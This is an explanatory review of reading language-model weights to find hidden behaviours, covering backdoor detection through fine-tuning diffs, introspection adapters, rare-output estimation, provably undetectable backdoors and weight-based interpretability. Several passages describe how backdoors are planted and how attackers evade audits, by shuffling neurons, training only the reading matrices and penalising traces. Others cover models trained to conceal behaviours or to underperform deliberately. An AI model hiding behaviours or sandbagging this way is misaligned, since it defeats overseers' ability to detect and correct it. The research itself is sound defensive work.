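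## What can weights show about inputs that nobody has tried?

Activations exist only for inputs that someone has run through the model. If a model misbehaves on one input in a million, a test on a million random inputs has about a 37% chance of missing the behaviour (0.999999^1,000,000). Reducing that chance to 5% takes about three million inputs. A widely used model will process far more than that after its release, so users are almost certain to run into behaviour that testers can easily miss.

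A neuron's weights can reveal what activates it even if nobody has tried that input. Suppose a ReLU neuron has 20 inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, with every weight equal to 1 and an offset of −19. It outputs 1 when all 20 inputs are 1, which happens on average once in 1,048,576 random trials, and 0 otherwise. There is a 39% chance that it outputs only 0 in a million random trials, in which case its recorded outputs are identical to those of a neuron that does nothing. Its weights and offset are still enough to work out exactly which inputs activate it.

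The odds are much worse for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone trains a model to show only when the input contains a secret trigger, such as an odd string of characters. Testers may never encounter the trigger in ordinary text, however much they use. Atkinson's warning about tools that depend on a dataset applies here too. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) applied PCA to the activations of a backdoored model. The leading components separated triggered prompts from the rest when the data contained 313 of them, but not when it contained 10.

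Tests can miss a hidden behaviour even when it has no secret trigger. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that its user is a woman. Two methods for comparing it with the original model missed this because the assumption rarely affected the answers to the 1,000 real user prompts in the test.

This coverage problem is a reason to study the weights. But a large network is much harder to interpret than one neuron, and most attempts so far have started with an easier version of the task.

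### Subtracting one model from another

Developers often train a base model further on new data, which is called fine-tuning. If the base model is public, anyone can subtract its weights from those of the fine-tuned model and study only what changed.

The way training updates weights gives us reason to expect structure in the difference. One training step on one token adds a rank-one update to a weight matrix. The update reads the activation vector that entered the matrix and writes a direction that lowers the training loss. If thousands of examples share a trigger and a response, many of their updates will roughly align and sum to a few strong directions.

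Zhong and Raghunathan look for these directions in the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream (the output matrices of the attention block and the MLP). They subtract the base model's version of each matrix, apply SVD to the difference, and keep the 20 write directions with the largest singular values for each matrix. This gives 40 directions per layer without running the model on any input.

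To turn the directions into an alarm, they then ran about 50,000 ordinary conversations through the model and recorded the lowest and highest cosine similarity between each direction and the activations. Any later input that falls outside one of these ranges raises the alarm. The expected rate of false alarms is easy to bound. A new ordinary input has a 1 in n chance of being the highest of n inputs on a given direction, and the same chance of being the lowest, so with t directions the false alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. For 1,000 directions and 50,000 inputs that is 4%. The measured rates were much lower:

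| How the backdoor got in | Backdoor types tested | Triggered inputs flagged | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) | 5 | 100% for four types, 67% for one | 0.2–0.4% |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 3 | 100% for two types, 93% for one | 0.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on poisoned feedback | 1 | 99.8% | 0.7% |

(LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original matrices alone and trains a low-rank matrix to add to each of them.)

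Zhong and Raghunathan summarise these results as 93% to 100%, which omits the 67% result. They attribute that result to trigger words, such as "2024" and "OpenAI", that were common in the ordinary conversations. But when they trained a similar model with rarer trigger words, the share flagged by the end of the reply rose only to 70%, so common words can't be the whole explanation. That model was also somewhat incoherent, which makes the comparison less reliable.

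On the five models with poisoned feedback, Zhong and Raghunathan also tried a simpler alarm that measures the distance between the fine-tuned model's activations and the base model's. It caught between 12% and 97% of triggered prompts, depending on the model, while the weight directions caught at least 98.7% on each. Safety training and poisoning both move the activations, and a single distance can't separate the two. The weight-based alarm also depended on the base model. When they applied SVD to the fine-tuned weights alone, it still caught every triggered prompt in two of the five models, but in another it caught only 7% and raised false alarms on about 10% of ordinary inputs.

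The difference can also expose abilities that training was meant to remove. One of the models had been trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security. Zhong and Raghunathan restored 77% of its original performance on a test of the hazardous biology by changing its activations along the weight directions. The knowledge was still in the weights, although the model no longer showed it in response to ordinary questions.

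An alarm of this kind can catch a trigger the first time anyone uses it, an advantage over methods that need examples, but it doesn't tell an auditor before release what the backdoor does. To interpret the directions, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public models and had GPT-5.1 describe the ones at the extremes of each direction. For example, an unusual number of directions in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B involved emojis, and the model did use emojis more often than the other two. But this step again depends on which inputs are tried, and they acknowledge that a backdoor would stay hidden unless some of the conversations contained its trigger.

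Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, avoid it by translating the directions into words. In the basic translation, they multiply a direction by the unembedding matrix and list the highest-scoring tokens. Later layers may change what a middle-layer direction means, so they first multiply it by a matrix that approximates the effect of those layers, computed by averaging the base model's Jacobians on ordinary text. For a backdoor that makes the model bring up whales, a good translation should put "whale" near the top of the list.

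Petrowitsch and colleagues trained five kinds of backdoor, some with variants, into a model with 4 billion parameters, giving 12 test cases. In 11 of them, the best version of their method placed a word describing the hidden behaviour among its first ten words, without any triggered input. They stress that this score is not a detector, because computing it requires knowing the right word. An auditor would have to pick that word out of many lists, several for each layer.

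### Traces on unrelated text

Fine-tuning a behaviour into a model often leaves traces on inputs that don't call for that behaviour, contrary to what the coverage argument assumes. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through a base model and its fine-tuned version. They averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens and translated the averages into words. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats after fine-tuning only on lists of numbers, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

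A GPT-5 agent received such readings, along with text that the model produced when the difference was added to its activations. With these and up to five questions to the models, the agent identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. An agent with 50 questions but no readings did so for 39%.

Outputs on unrelated text can be just as informative. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for tokens that the fine-tuned model scores higher than the base model does, and finds relevant ones even when the fine-tuning objective was hidden among normal-looking data. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) amplifies the difference between the two models' scores while generating text. The method needs no access to the weights, and it recovered passages of the fine-tuning data word for word, where the activation method of Minder and colleagues recovered only the rough subject.

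These results considerably weaken the case for reading weights when the fine-tuning is narrow. Minder and colleagues think the traces come from overfitting. If every training example is about cake baking, a model can lower its loss by favouring text about cake baking whatever the input. To test this, they reset the fine-tuned model's activations along the trace to the base model's values. All three models they tested got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting unrelated text.

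The traces fade when the training data is more varied, as that explanation predicts. Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts reduced them substantially. With equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the broad topic, although some models also learned the intended facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace. The method would therefore probably miss a rare behaviour that a model picked up during broad training.

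An attacker can also deliberately remove these traces. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a second version of each backdoor with a penalty for departing from the base model on inputs without the trigger. The words that reveal the backdoor dropped far down the lists ranked using activations and outputs, but the best weight-based method was mostly unaffected.

Attackers can also evade weight comparisons. Shuffling the neurons of each MLP layer, as Atkinson did with his classifiers, makes the difference from the base model large in every direction. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that the size of the difference would reveal the shuffling, but an auditor still wouldn't know what it conceals. An attacker can also train only the matrices that read from the residual stream and leave those that write to it unchanged. Both tricks defeated the weight methods of Petrowitsch and colleagues but not the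 activation and output comparisons. No single method withstood every attack, so an auditor with access to both models should compare them in more than one way.

The reading matrices may contain clues to the trigger itself. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran every token in the vocabulary through the suspect model and ranked the tokens by how well their activations matched the directions the reading matrices had learned to respond to. The trigger came first or second unless the hidden behaviour dominated the training data, in which case words from the behaviour came first. But the trigger ranked just as high in a control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers. The ranking therefore shows what the model learned to detect during fine-tuning, and someone still has to test the candidates to see which ones set off a behaviour.

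### Asking the model what changed

Lists of words leave a lot of interpretation to the auditor. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to describe its own fine-tuning in a sentence. They made 4,760 fine-tuned versions of a model, each of which brought up its own secret topic when a message began with the right three-digit code. They also made an adapter, a small LoRA change to the weights that could be added to any of these versions. To train it, they added it to 4,660 of the versions in turn, asked "What topic were you trained on?", and adjusted only the adapter until the answers were right.

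One 4-billion-parameter model's answers averaged 4.76 on a scale from 1 to 5 for the other 100 versions, whose topics were not in the adapter's training data. Asking the same question without the adapter gave a score of 1.21, and asking 20 ordinary questions gave 1.38. The questions never included the code. The adapter also worked when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code.

An adapter trained on secret topics did not work for other kinds of change. It scored 1.25 at summarising news stories that a model had learned, while an adapter trained for that task scored 4.22. When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the code instead of the topic, it got 0 out of 100 right on each of five models, no better than guessing.

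In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues got much broader results by using a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and training on eight categories of behaviour. They also added a training stage that rewards accurate reports over invented ones. They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained not to confess to them. An investigating agent with the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool and 44% for the best earlier tool that uses a model's internals. The adapter also gave useful reports on models that had learned to comply with harmful requests written in cipher, even though none of its training examples involved ciphers.

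The adapter often reports behaviours from its training in models that don't have them. It reported deliberate underperformance in 33% of answers from two models that did underperform on purpose, but also in 16% of answers from similar models that didn't. An auditor with one unfamiliar model and no comparison group would struggle to interpret such a report.

It is also doubtful whether these adapters interpret weights. Atkinson's transformer took weights as input, but these adapters never receive the weight difference. The fine-tuned model runs on a question with the adapter added, and the adapter may be putting into words a trace that fine-tuning already left in the activations. Goel and colleagues leave this open. Shenoy and colleagues found that a rank-one adapter confined to one layer kept 69% of the full adapter's performance, and that even adding one fixed vector to the activations more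 than doubled the rate of correct reports. They conclude that the information is already accessible inside the model and that a slight intervention is enough to elicit it. The backdoors that Petrowitsch and colleagues trained to leave no trace would be a good test of how much the adapters depend on such traces.

### Estimating the chance of a rare output

All of these comparisons need an earlier version of the model. Since 2024, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, has worked on a problem that needs only one version, which is to estimate how likely a model is to produce a precisely defined output on inputs drawn from a given distribution. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) studies the case where the output is a single token that the model ranks first. Sampling works if the probability is well above 1/n for n samples. If the probability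 is far below 1/n, the output almost never appears in the samples, so sampling can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

One alternative for the neuron with 20 inputs is to fit a normal curve to the sum of its inputs. A thousand samples are enough to estimate the sum's mean, which is 10, and its standard deviation, which is about 2.2. The curve puts the chance of reaching 20 at about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The true value is 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, so the estimate is about 11 times too high, but it is much more informative than a count of zero. Activations recorded on ordinary inputs thus contain some indirect evidence about the rare case. Someone who reads the weights and knows that the inputs are independent can calculate the probability exactly, without sampling. All 20 inputs have to be 1, so the probability is (1/2)²⁰.

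Nobody can do that calculation for a whole language model, where the inputs to each neuron depend on one another in complicated ways. The 2024 work compared two approximations on small transformers. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal values or output scores and estimates the tail, much as the normal curve was used for the neuron. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the output, then corrects the estimate for having searched. Both beat plain sampling, but importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, which relied more on the model's structure.

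*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to estimate probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. It still relies on sampling, but does it in steps, which is much more efficient than sampling directly. For the neuron, this would mean estimating how often the sum reaches 15, then how often it reaches 17 among those cases, and so on up to 20, and multiplying the results. Nine steps with a probability of one in ten each give 10⁻⁹.

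The same work introduces a better way to score estimates. Ordinary squared error barely changes when an estimate is 10⁻⁹ instead of 10⁻⁵, even though 10⁻⁵ is ten thousand times larger and an underestimate could hide a real failure. The new scores account for such differences and are lowest on average when the estimate equals the true probability.

Even a perfect estimator couldn't reveal a behaviour that nobody has thought of, because somebody has to specify the bad output beforehand. Its estimate would also apply only to the chosen distribution of inputs. A secret string may have a probability of 10⁻²⁰ in ordinary text, but an attacker who knows the string can type it at any time.

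### Backdoors that no test can find

Fully understanding a mechanism doesn't always reveal what triggers it. Goel and colleagues give the example of a short program that answers "yes" only if the hash of its input, a scrambled value computed from that input, matches a stored hash. Anyone who reads the program can see that some input may produce "yes", but there is no known practical way to find that input from the stored hash. They suggest that recovering triggers from a model's weights may be hard for a similar reason, though they call this partly speculation.

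In that program, anyone who reads the code can at least see the suspicious check. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that someone can hide even the existence of a backdoor. Both of their main results rest on standard cryptographic assumptions. One is that a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any model so that no efficient test can detect it by running the model. This is a strong form of the coverage problem, but it doesn't rule out finding the backdoor in the weights.

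The other result does rule that out, but for a narrower class of models. For certain algorithms that learn on top of randomly chosen features, a trainer can plant a backdoor that someone with the architecture, all the weights and the training data cannot detect. The trainer can do this while following a prescribed algorithm on prescribed data, and needs to tamper only with the random numbers.

The theorem means that no efficient method of inspecting weights is guaranteed to find every backdoor in every kind of model. It does not cover backdoors added to ordinary transformers by ordinary fine-tuning, and it doesn't imply that harmful behaviour a model learned by accident is hidden in this way. In the theorem's setting, the inspector also has no trusted earlier version of the model, which the weight comparisons relied on.

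*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who works only through the training labels can't achieve the same secrecy. The training has to teach the model a rule for recognising triggers, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker can't install it either. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the success rates for installing and reconstructing a learnable rule rose together. With a rule taken from a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

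The proof doesn't apply to attackers who write the rule directly into the weights or tamper with the random numbers. It is about recovering the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It also assumes that the defender already has correctly labelled inputs that contain the trigger, which a defender who has never seen the backdoor in action doesn't have.

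## How much can be read directly from the weights of an ordinary model?

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base version narrows the search to what fine-tuning changed. Without an earlier version for comparison, researchers have only the weights themselves, most of which have no meaning individually. Many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function, so a weight that is large in one set may be small in another. Researchers therefore have to start with quantities that are the same in all of these sets.

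### Different weights, same function

Shuffling the neurons of an MLP layer, as Atkinson did with his classifiers, moves the weights to new places without changing the output. ReLU neurons also allow a trade between input and output weights. Suppose a neuron has input weights (1, 2), no offset and an output weight of 3. Multiplying the input weights by 10 and dividing the output weight by 10 gives a neuron with the same effect, because ReLU(10z) = 10 × ReLU(z). An output weight of 0.3 could therefore belong to an important neuron. (GELU, the smooth activation function in GPT-2 and many other models, doesn't allow this trade exactly.)

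The query and key matrices of an attention head can change together in many more ways. The head scores a pair of tokens by the dot product of a query, W_Q r, and a key, W_K s, where r and s are the residual stream vectors at the two positions. If we multiply W_Q by an invertible matrix M, and W_K by the transposed inverse of M, the queries and keys change but their dot products stay the same. Here is a case with two-dimensional queries and keys, where M has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1):

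| Matrix | Rows before | Rows after |
|---|---|---|
| W_Q | (1, 2) and (0, 1) | (2, 5) and (1, 3) |
| W_K | (0, 1) and (1, 2) | (−1, −1) and (2, 3) |
| Transpose of W_Q times W_K | (0, 1) and (1, 4) | (0, 1) and (1, 4) |

All eight entries of W_Q and W_K have changed, and the largest singular value of W_Q has grown from 2.4 to 6.2. But for r = (0, 1) and s = (0, 1), the original head computes the query (2, 1) and the key (1, 2), the changed head computes (5, 3) and (−1, 3), and the dot product is 4 in both heads. The value and output matrices can change together in the same way.

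The product of the query and key matrices is thus safer to interpret than either factor. But its entries still refer to the axes of the residual stream, so they change when the stream is rotated. An entry has a fixed meaning only if its row and column both correspond to things that don't rotate. Tokens are the best choice because the vocabulary is the same however training turns out. Neurons also work if we multiply each neuron's input weight by its output weight, so that any rescaling cancels. The singular values of whole products and the angles between stream directions also stay the same under rotation.

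Even scores between tokens are meaningful only relative to one another. Adding the same amount to all of a query's attention scores leaves the attention pattern unchanged, and adding the same amount to every token's output score leaves the prediction unchanged. A score of 3 for "in" attending to "keep" is high or low only compared with the scores for the other tokens that "in" could attend to.

### From token to token

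Elhage and colleagues interpreted the weights of transformers with one layer of attention heads and no MLP layer in terms of input and output tokens. Apart from the attention pattern, such a model is linear, so its output is a sum over paths. One path runs directly from the embedding to the unembedding, and each head adds another.

For each attention head, two tables can be computed from the weights, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the query and key matrices together, with the embedding matrix on both sides, gives the attention score for every pair of current and earlier tokens. Multiplying the embedding, value, output and unembedding matrices gives the amount by which an earlier token, if the head attends to it, raises the logit of each possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, each table has about 2.5 billion entries.

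If the current token B gives an earlier token A a high attention score, and attending to A raises the probability that C comes next, the head has learned what Elhage and colleagues call a skip-trigram, "A … B C", such as "keep … in mind". Most of the patterns they found by searching for large entries were forms of copying, where a token raises its own probability later in the text. Some depended on how the vocabulary splits words. " Ralph" with a space in front is one token, but without the space it is split into "R" and "alph", and some heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and predict "alph". Others make sense only with outside knowledge, such as "Israel … K" raising the probability of "nes" because the Israeli parliament is the Knesset.

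The tables also explain some errors. One table determines how strongly "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and the other determines what "keep" adds to the prediction, whichever word attended to it. A head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". We can predict this error without seeing the model make it, although we need to know some English to recognise it as an error.

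The table has billions of entries, too many for anyone to look through, so Elhage and colleagues also tried to detect copying with a summary statistic. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix simply multiplies by a number, called the eigenvalue. In the value-output table, a positive eigenvalue roughly corresponds to a group of tokens that raise one another's probability. Random matrices have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, but in 10 of the model's 12 heads the eigenvalues were mostly positive. This is strong evidence of copying but not proof. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, −3) and (2, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, but its first diagonal entry is −1, so the first token lowers its own score.

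### Links between heads

In a two-layer model, the output of a first-layer head can become part of a second-layer head's queries, keys or values. To find such pairs, Elhage and colleagues multiply a matrix from each head to get the virtual weights between them, then divide the size of this product by the sizes of both factors. If both factors are rank-one, the result is the absolute value of the cosine between the direction the first head writes and the direction the second head reads. Even unrelated matrices score above zero, so Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shapes.

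In one two-layer model, the connection that stood out ran from a first-layer head that attends to the previous token to the keys of several second-layer heads. Each position's key therefore carries information about the token before it, and a second-layer head can look for places where that token matches the current one. If a name split into "D", "urs" and "ley" has already occurred, the head attends from a new "D" to the old "urs" and predicts "urs" again. Elhage and colleagues call such a second-layer head an induction head. To test the account, they gave the model a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics are useless, and the heads attended to the expected positions.

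They later found a software error in their connection scores. The corrected scores still showed the main link but also showed others, including those from a head that attends to the last several tokens and feeds two of the induction heads. The simpler account had already passed the test on random tokens, so an account can predict a head's behaviour correctly and still miss some of its connections.

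The number of paths is another difficulty. With 12 heads per layer, two layers give 169 paths from input to output, of which 144 pass through a head in each layer. An ablation showed that these 144 paths contributed little in the two-layer model, so Elhage and colleagues could set them aside. Twelve such layers would give about 23 trillion paths, even without MLP layers.

### The rest of the context

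Elhage and colleagues wrote that their method makes all the parameters of a one-layer attention model understandable, in the sense that we understand a giant linear regression or a large database. But softmax makes every entry's effect depend on the other tokens in the text. Suppose that, for the current token "in", "keep" has a score of 2 and ten other tokens have a score of 0. "Keep" then gets e²/(e² + 10), or 42%, of the head's attention. If the text contains one more token, with a score of 6, that share drops to 1.8%. This makes the push from "keep" towards "mind" as the next token 24 times weaker, although the entries for "keep", "in" and "mind" are unchanged. If the extra token also has a value vector near zero, it effectively turns the head off. A token typical of program code could in this way turn off patterns that hold only in ordinary prose.

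Competition for attention lets a model compute things that no sum of skip-trigrams can. One example is predicting the word after the colon in the four texts "hot summer: normal", "cold winter: normal", "hot winter: odd" and "cold summer: odd". In a sum of skip-trigrams, each earlier word adds a fixed amount in favour of "normal". The amounts for "hot" and "summer" must have a positive sum, and so must those for "cold" and "winter", so the total of all four must be positive. But the two "odd" texts require the same total to be negative, so no fixed amounts work.

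Two attention heads can judge whether a temperature is normal for a season. In one, "cold" has a huge attention score and writes nothing, while "hot" has a very low score, so the head reads the season only in texts with "hot". In those texts, it writes "normal" for "summer" and "odd" for "winter". The other head swaps the roles of "hot" and "cold" and gives the opposite answers. Someone who only added up what "summer" writes in the two heads would get zero and wrongly conclude that the season doesn't matter.

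Elhage and colleagues mention in a note that the attention pattern depends on all the earlier tokens. One can defend their reading by treating skip-trigrams as competitors, with the scores determining which of them win in a given text. On this view, the tables are complete, because they contain the scores for "hot" and "cold" as well as the seasons. A commenter on *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, however, suspects that some researchers went wrong because they kept thinking of one-layer attention models as sets of skip-trigrams, "which they are not".

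The tables as a whole are a correct description, but a single entry doesn't by itself show how the model behaves. No one can check 50,000 possible competitors for every entry. To know which tokens actually compete, a researcher has to know which ones occur together, and that information comes from text. Elhage and colleagues add that a head may have a weight of zero for a useful pattern because another head already handles it.

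### Normalisation, neurons and distance

Layer normalisation also breaks the chain of matrix products in ordinary transformers. Before a layer reads the residual stream, layer normalisation subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies learned weights and offsets. Only the division varies with the input, so Elhage and colleagues fold the other steps into the neighbouring matrices. The division changes the vector's length but not its direction. If the standard deviation is four times as large on one input as on another, the same contribution from an early head is scaled to a quarter of the size. We can still compare contributions to the same layer's input, since they are all divided by the same number, but not the strengths of paths through different layers.

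The activation function in an MLP layer is a bigger obstacle to reading the weights, because a neuron's output isn't proportional to its input. Suppose a ReLU neuron has an offset of −1 and a weight of 0.6 on each of two features. At strength 1, either feature alone leaves the neuron at 0, while both together bring it to 0.2. Multiplying input weights by output weights would wrongly imply that each feature has an effect on its own. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, so this affects most of the model. Matrix products still describe what goes into a neuron and, for the last MLP layer, how its neurons affect the output scores, but connecting the two requires knowing whether the neuron is active.

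Many newer models also use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. Because the rotation comes between the query and key matrices, a head has a different product of the two for every distance between tokens, instead of one table for all distances.

### Labels from the vocabulary

In a deep model, researchers often relate the weights only to the model's output tokens. They take the direction that an MLP neuron writes and use the unembedding matrix to translate it into a list of tokens, as Petrowitsch and colleagues did with fine-tuning directions. Geva and colleagues introduced this method in 2022, and *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) extends it to the model's other matrices.

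One of its tests used two copies of the language model BERT that Google had trained from different random starting weights. The axes of their residual streams are unrelated, but the two copies share a vocabulary. After projecting both sets of weights onto that vocabulary, the researchers could match the layers of one copy to those of the other. This would be unlikely if the projections were mostly noise, but it shows only that they are consistent, not that the projected words describe what the weights do. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to judge the sentiment of film reviews, and projecting the changes in its weights gave words that express approval or disapproval.

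According to the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), the main weakness of this approach is its assumption that vectors in the middle of the model use the same directions as the output vocabulary. A neuron in an early layer may write a direction that only a later layer reads, so its list of tokens can be meaningless even if the neuron is important. The averaged Jacobians of Petrowitsch and colleagues partly correct for this, but computing them requires running the model on text.

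*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) reports that researchers had used such projections on attention heads mostly to confirm what they had already learned in other ways. The paper makes them its main tool, inferring what a head does from how its parameters map input tokens to output tokens, without any training and without running the model. If a head turned countries into their capitals, for example, its mapping would have large entries for pairs such as "France" and "Paris" or "Japan" and "Tokyo". Looking at whole mappings is sensible because a single large entry could easily be a coincidence.

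### Labelling latents without a dataset

In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) apply vocabulary projection to transcoder latents. Their method, WeightLens, works through the model from the first layer to the last and needs neither example texts nor a language model to write explanations.

For each latent, WeightLens multiplies the encoder vector by the embedding matrix and keeps the tokens whose values stand out. In GPT-2 small, the threshold is four standard deviations from the average. It then finds latents in earlier layers whose decoder vectors have an unusually large dot product with this encoder vector, and adds the tokens that describe those latents to the candidates. Finally, it runs the candidates through the model and drops every token that fails to activate the latent. The decoder vector can also give a list of tokens that the latent promotes, but WeightLens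 cannot check that list.

The check on the candidates is important because, if the values followed a normal curve, one or two of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would pass the threshold by chance for every latent. Golimblevskaia and colleagues also found strong connections in the weights that don't hold in every context. Interference can produce such connections. But the check requires running the model, so the final descriptions don't come from weights alone.

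WeightLens gave a confirmed description for 58.8% of the latents in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared its descriptions of about 250 latents per layer in Gemma with descriptions based on activations, using a language model as the judge. New texts that the judge wrote from WeightLens descriptions activated the latent at least as reliably as those it wrote from activation-based descriptions. However, texts unrelated to the description were less likely to activate the latent when the description was based on activations. We would expect this if many latents respond to more than the single tokens WeightLens can find.

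In the middle layers of Gemma and Llama, few latents had a confirmed description. Most latents in Gemma's layer 12 respond to very specific patterns that depend on context. Activation-based methods also gave poor descriptions of the latents that WeightLens couldn't describe, so the comparison doesn't simply favour activations. WeightLens's descriptions also reflect any faults in the transcoder whose weights it reads.

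### Singular vectors

Singular value decomposition can split up a head's query-key or value-output product without a second network. Changing the head's matrices together in ways that preserve their product doesn't affect the result. Millidge and Black (2022) projected singular vectors of attention heads and MLP matrices onto the vocabulary and had a language model label the resulting lists of tokens. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* objects that such a label leaves out the mapping from inputs to outputs. For example, a list of fire-related words may show what a head can write without showing which inputs make it write them.

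Readable lists are also weaker evidence than they seem. Applying SVD to a table of how often each word occurs in each document, an early text-search technique, produces readable groups of words too. If two singular values are nearly equal, a tiny change in the weights can mix the corresponding directions, so neither direction means much on its own.

Later work has better checks. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) labels the five strongest pairs of directions in heads of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, without using any images. In one head, different pairs stand for letters such as C, M and S. For many heads, the labels agree with those from TextSpan, a method that uses activations. Because the weight-based labels don't depend on a test set, they avoid the errors that activation-based labels can have when the set lacks some kind of image. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting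 Attention Head Channels* (2026) labels the top three singular vectors of every head in Llama 3.2-1B. It tests whether each label predicts which texts activate the direction, and uses ablation to check that the directions matter. This method gets the directions from the weights but interprets them using activations on text.

Singular vectors are always at right angles to each other, so it isn't obvious why they should match features in superposition, which aren't. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) studied this in a small network that learns both the feature directions and an attention head. With 20 features in 10 dimensions and no head, the features formed ten pairs of opposite directions. When the head had to respond to one feature in the current token and another in the earlier token, those two features moved to right angles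 with all the others. The query-key product then had one large singular value, whose two singular vectors matched the two features.

Franco and colleagues also proved a more general result for a head with one such pair of features. If x is the feature in the current token, the corresponding singular vector is proportional to Σ⁻¹x, where Σ measures how all the features are spread across the space. If the features are spread evenly, Σ⁻¹x points along x. If the spread is four times larger along one axis of a plane than along the other, and x lies halfway between the axes, the singular vector is 31 degrees away from x. In the small network, the average cosine between singular vectors and features stayed above 0.75 even with spreads nearly as uneven as the most extreme the team estimated for GPT-2. A cosine of 0.75 is an angle of 41 degrees, so a singular vector can suggest a feature but may not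 give its exact direction.

Nobody has a list of a real language model's true features to compare with, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of their theory. A head's score for two tokens is a sum with one term for each singular value, and if the singular vectors match features, only a few terms should be large on a given input. They used sentences such as "After Anna and Tom left the office, Tom handed the keys to", where the model should answer "Anna". In the relevant heads of the small model Pythia-160M, one to four terms were typically enough to explain why the head preferred one token to the others. The effect disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values. Some heads needed more terms, perhaps because they use more features.

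The largest terms often came from the smallest singular values. *Small Singular Values Matter* reports something similar for whole weight matrices. Trained matrices differ most from random ones at both ends of the range of singular values, and the singular vectors there overlap with the main directions in the activations. Labelling only the top three or five directions of a head can therefore miss the ones that contribute most on a particular input. Franco and colleagues found the relevant directions by running the model and looking at the terms.

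*Beyond Components* (2025) also uses data to select directions. It trains switches on the same kind of sentence to turn singular directions on or off, and finds several independent functions inside single heads. In a head already known to matter for the task, one direction distinguishes people and things from actions. This is an advantage over treating a head as one unit. However, the switches only show which directions matter for this task, so they don't reveal what the head does elsewhere.

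*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* applies SVD to MLP matrices and presents it as a training-free alternative to SAEs and transcoders. SVD keeps the original weights, but its directions may not be the right units in an MLP layer. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, while a singular vector of the input matrix usually spreads over many neurons. Two such directions can therefore interact after the activation function even though they are orthogonal before it.

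Attention heads have no activation function of that kind, but they have few dimensions, often 64 or 128, and at most that many singular pairs. When Franco and colleagues gave the head in their small network more features than it had dimensions, most singular vectors still matched a feature, but the least important features shared singular vectors.

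## Why do weights mislead when the same direction is used in many contexts?

Features share directions throughout a model that uses superposition, not only in its attention heads. If the features on both sides of a weight matrix overlap, the connections between them overlap too, so changing one connection affects others. Researchers at Anthropic call this weight superposition. It produces interference weights, which can be large even though they do nothing useful.

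### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a network has to compress three features, A, B and C, into a two-dimensional vector and then recover them. It gives each feature a direction of length one, with 120 degrees between any two. The virtual weight from one feature to another is the dot product of their directions. That is 1 from each feature to itself and cos 120° = −0.5 to each of the others:

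| | From A | From B | From C |
|---|---|---|---|
| To A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| To B | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| To C | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Anyone who read this table like a program would conclude that the three features suppress one another. But the network applies a ReLU to each output, which hides most of the suppression:

| Features present, each at strength 1 | Outputs before the ReLU | Outputs after the ReLU |
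|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| A, B and C | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The negative weights don't affect the result when A occurs alone, but when A and B occur together, each comes out at half its strength. Rare features seldom occur together, so the network can store a third feature with only occasional errors.

Training cannot turn the −0.5 entries into zeros while keeping the ones, because a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has rank three, and a product of matrices that passes through two dimensions has rank at most two.

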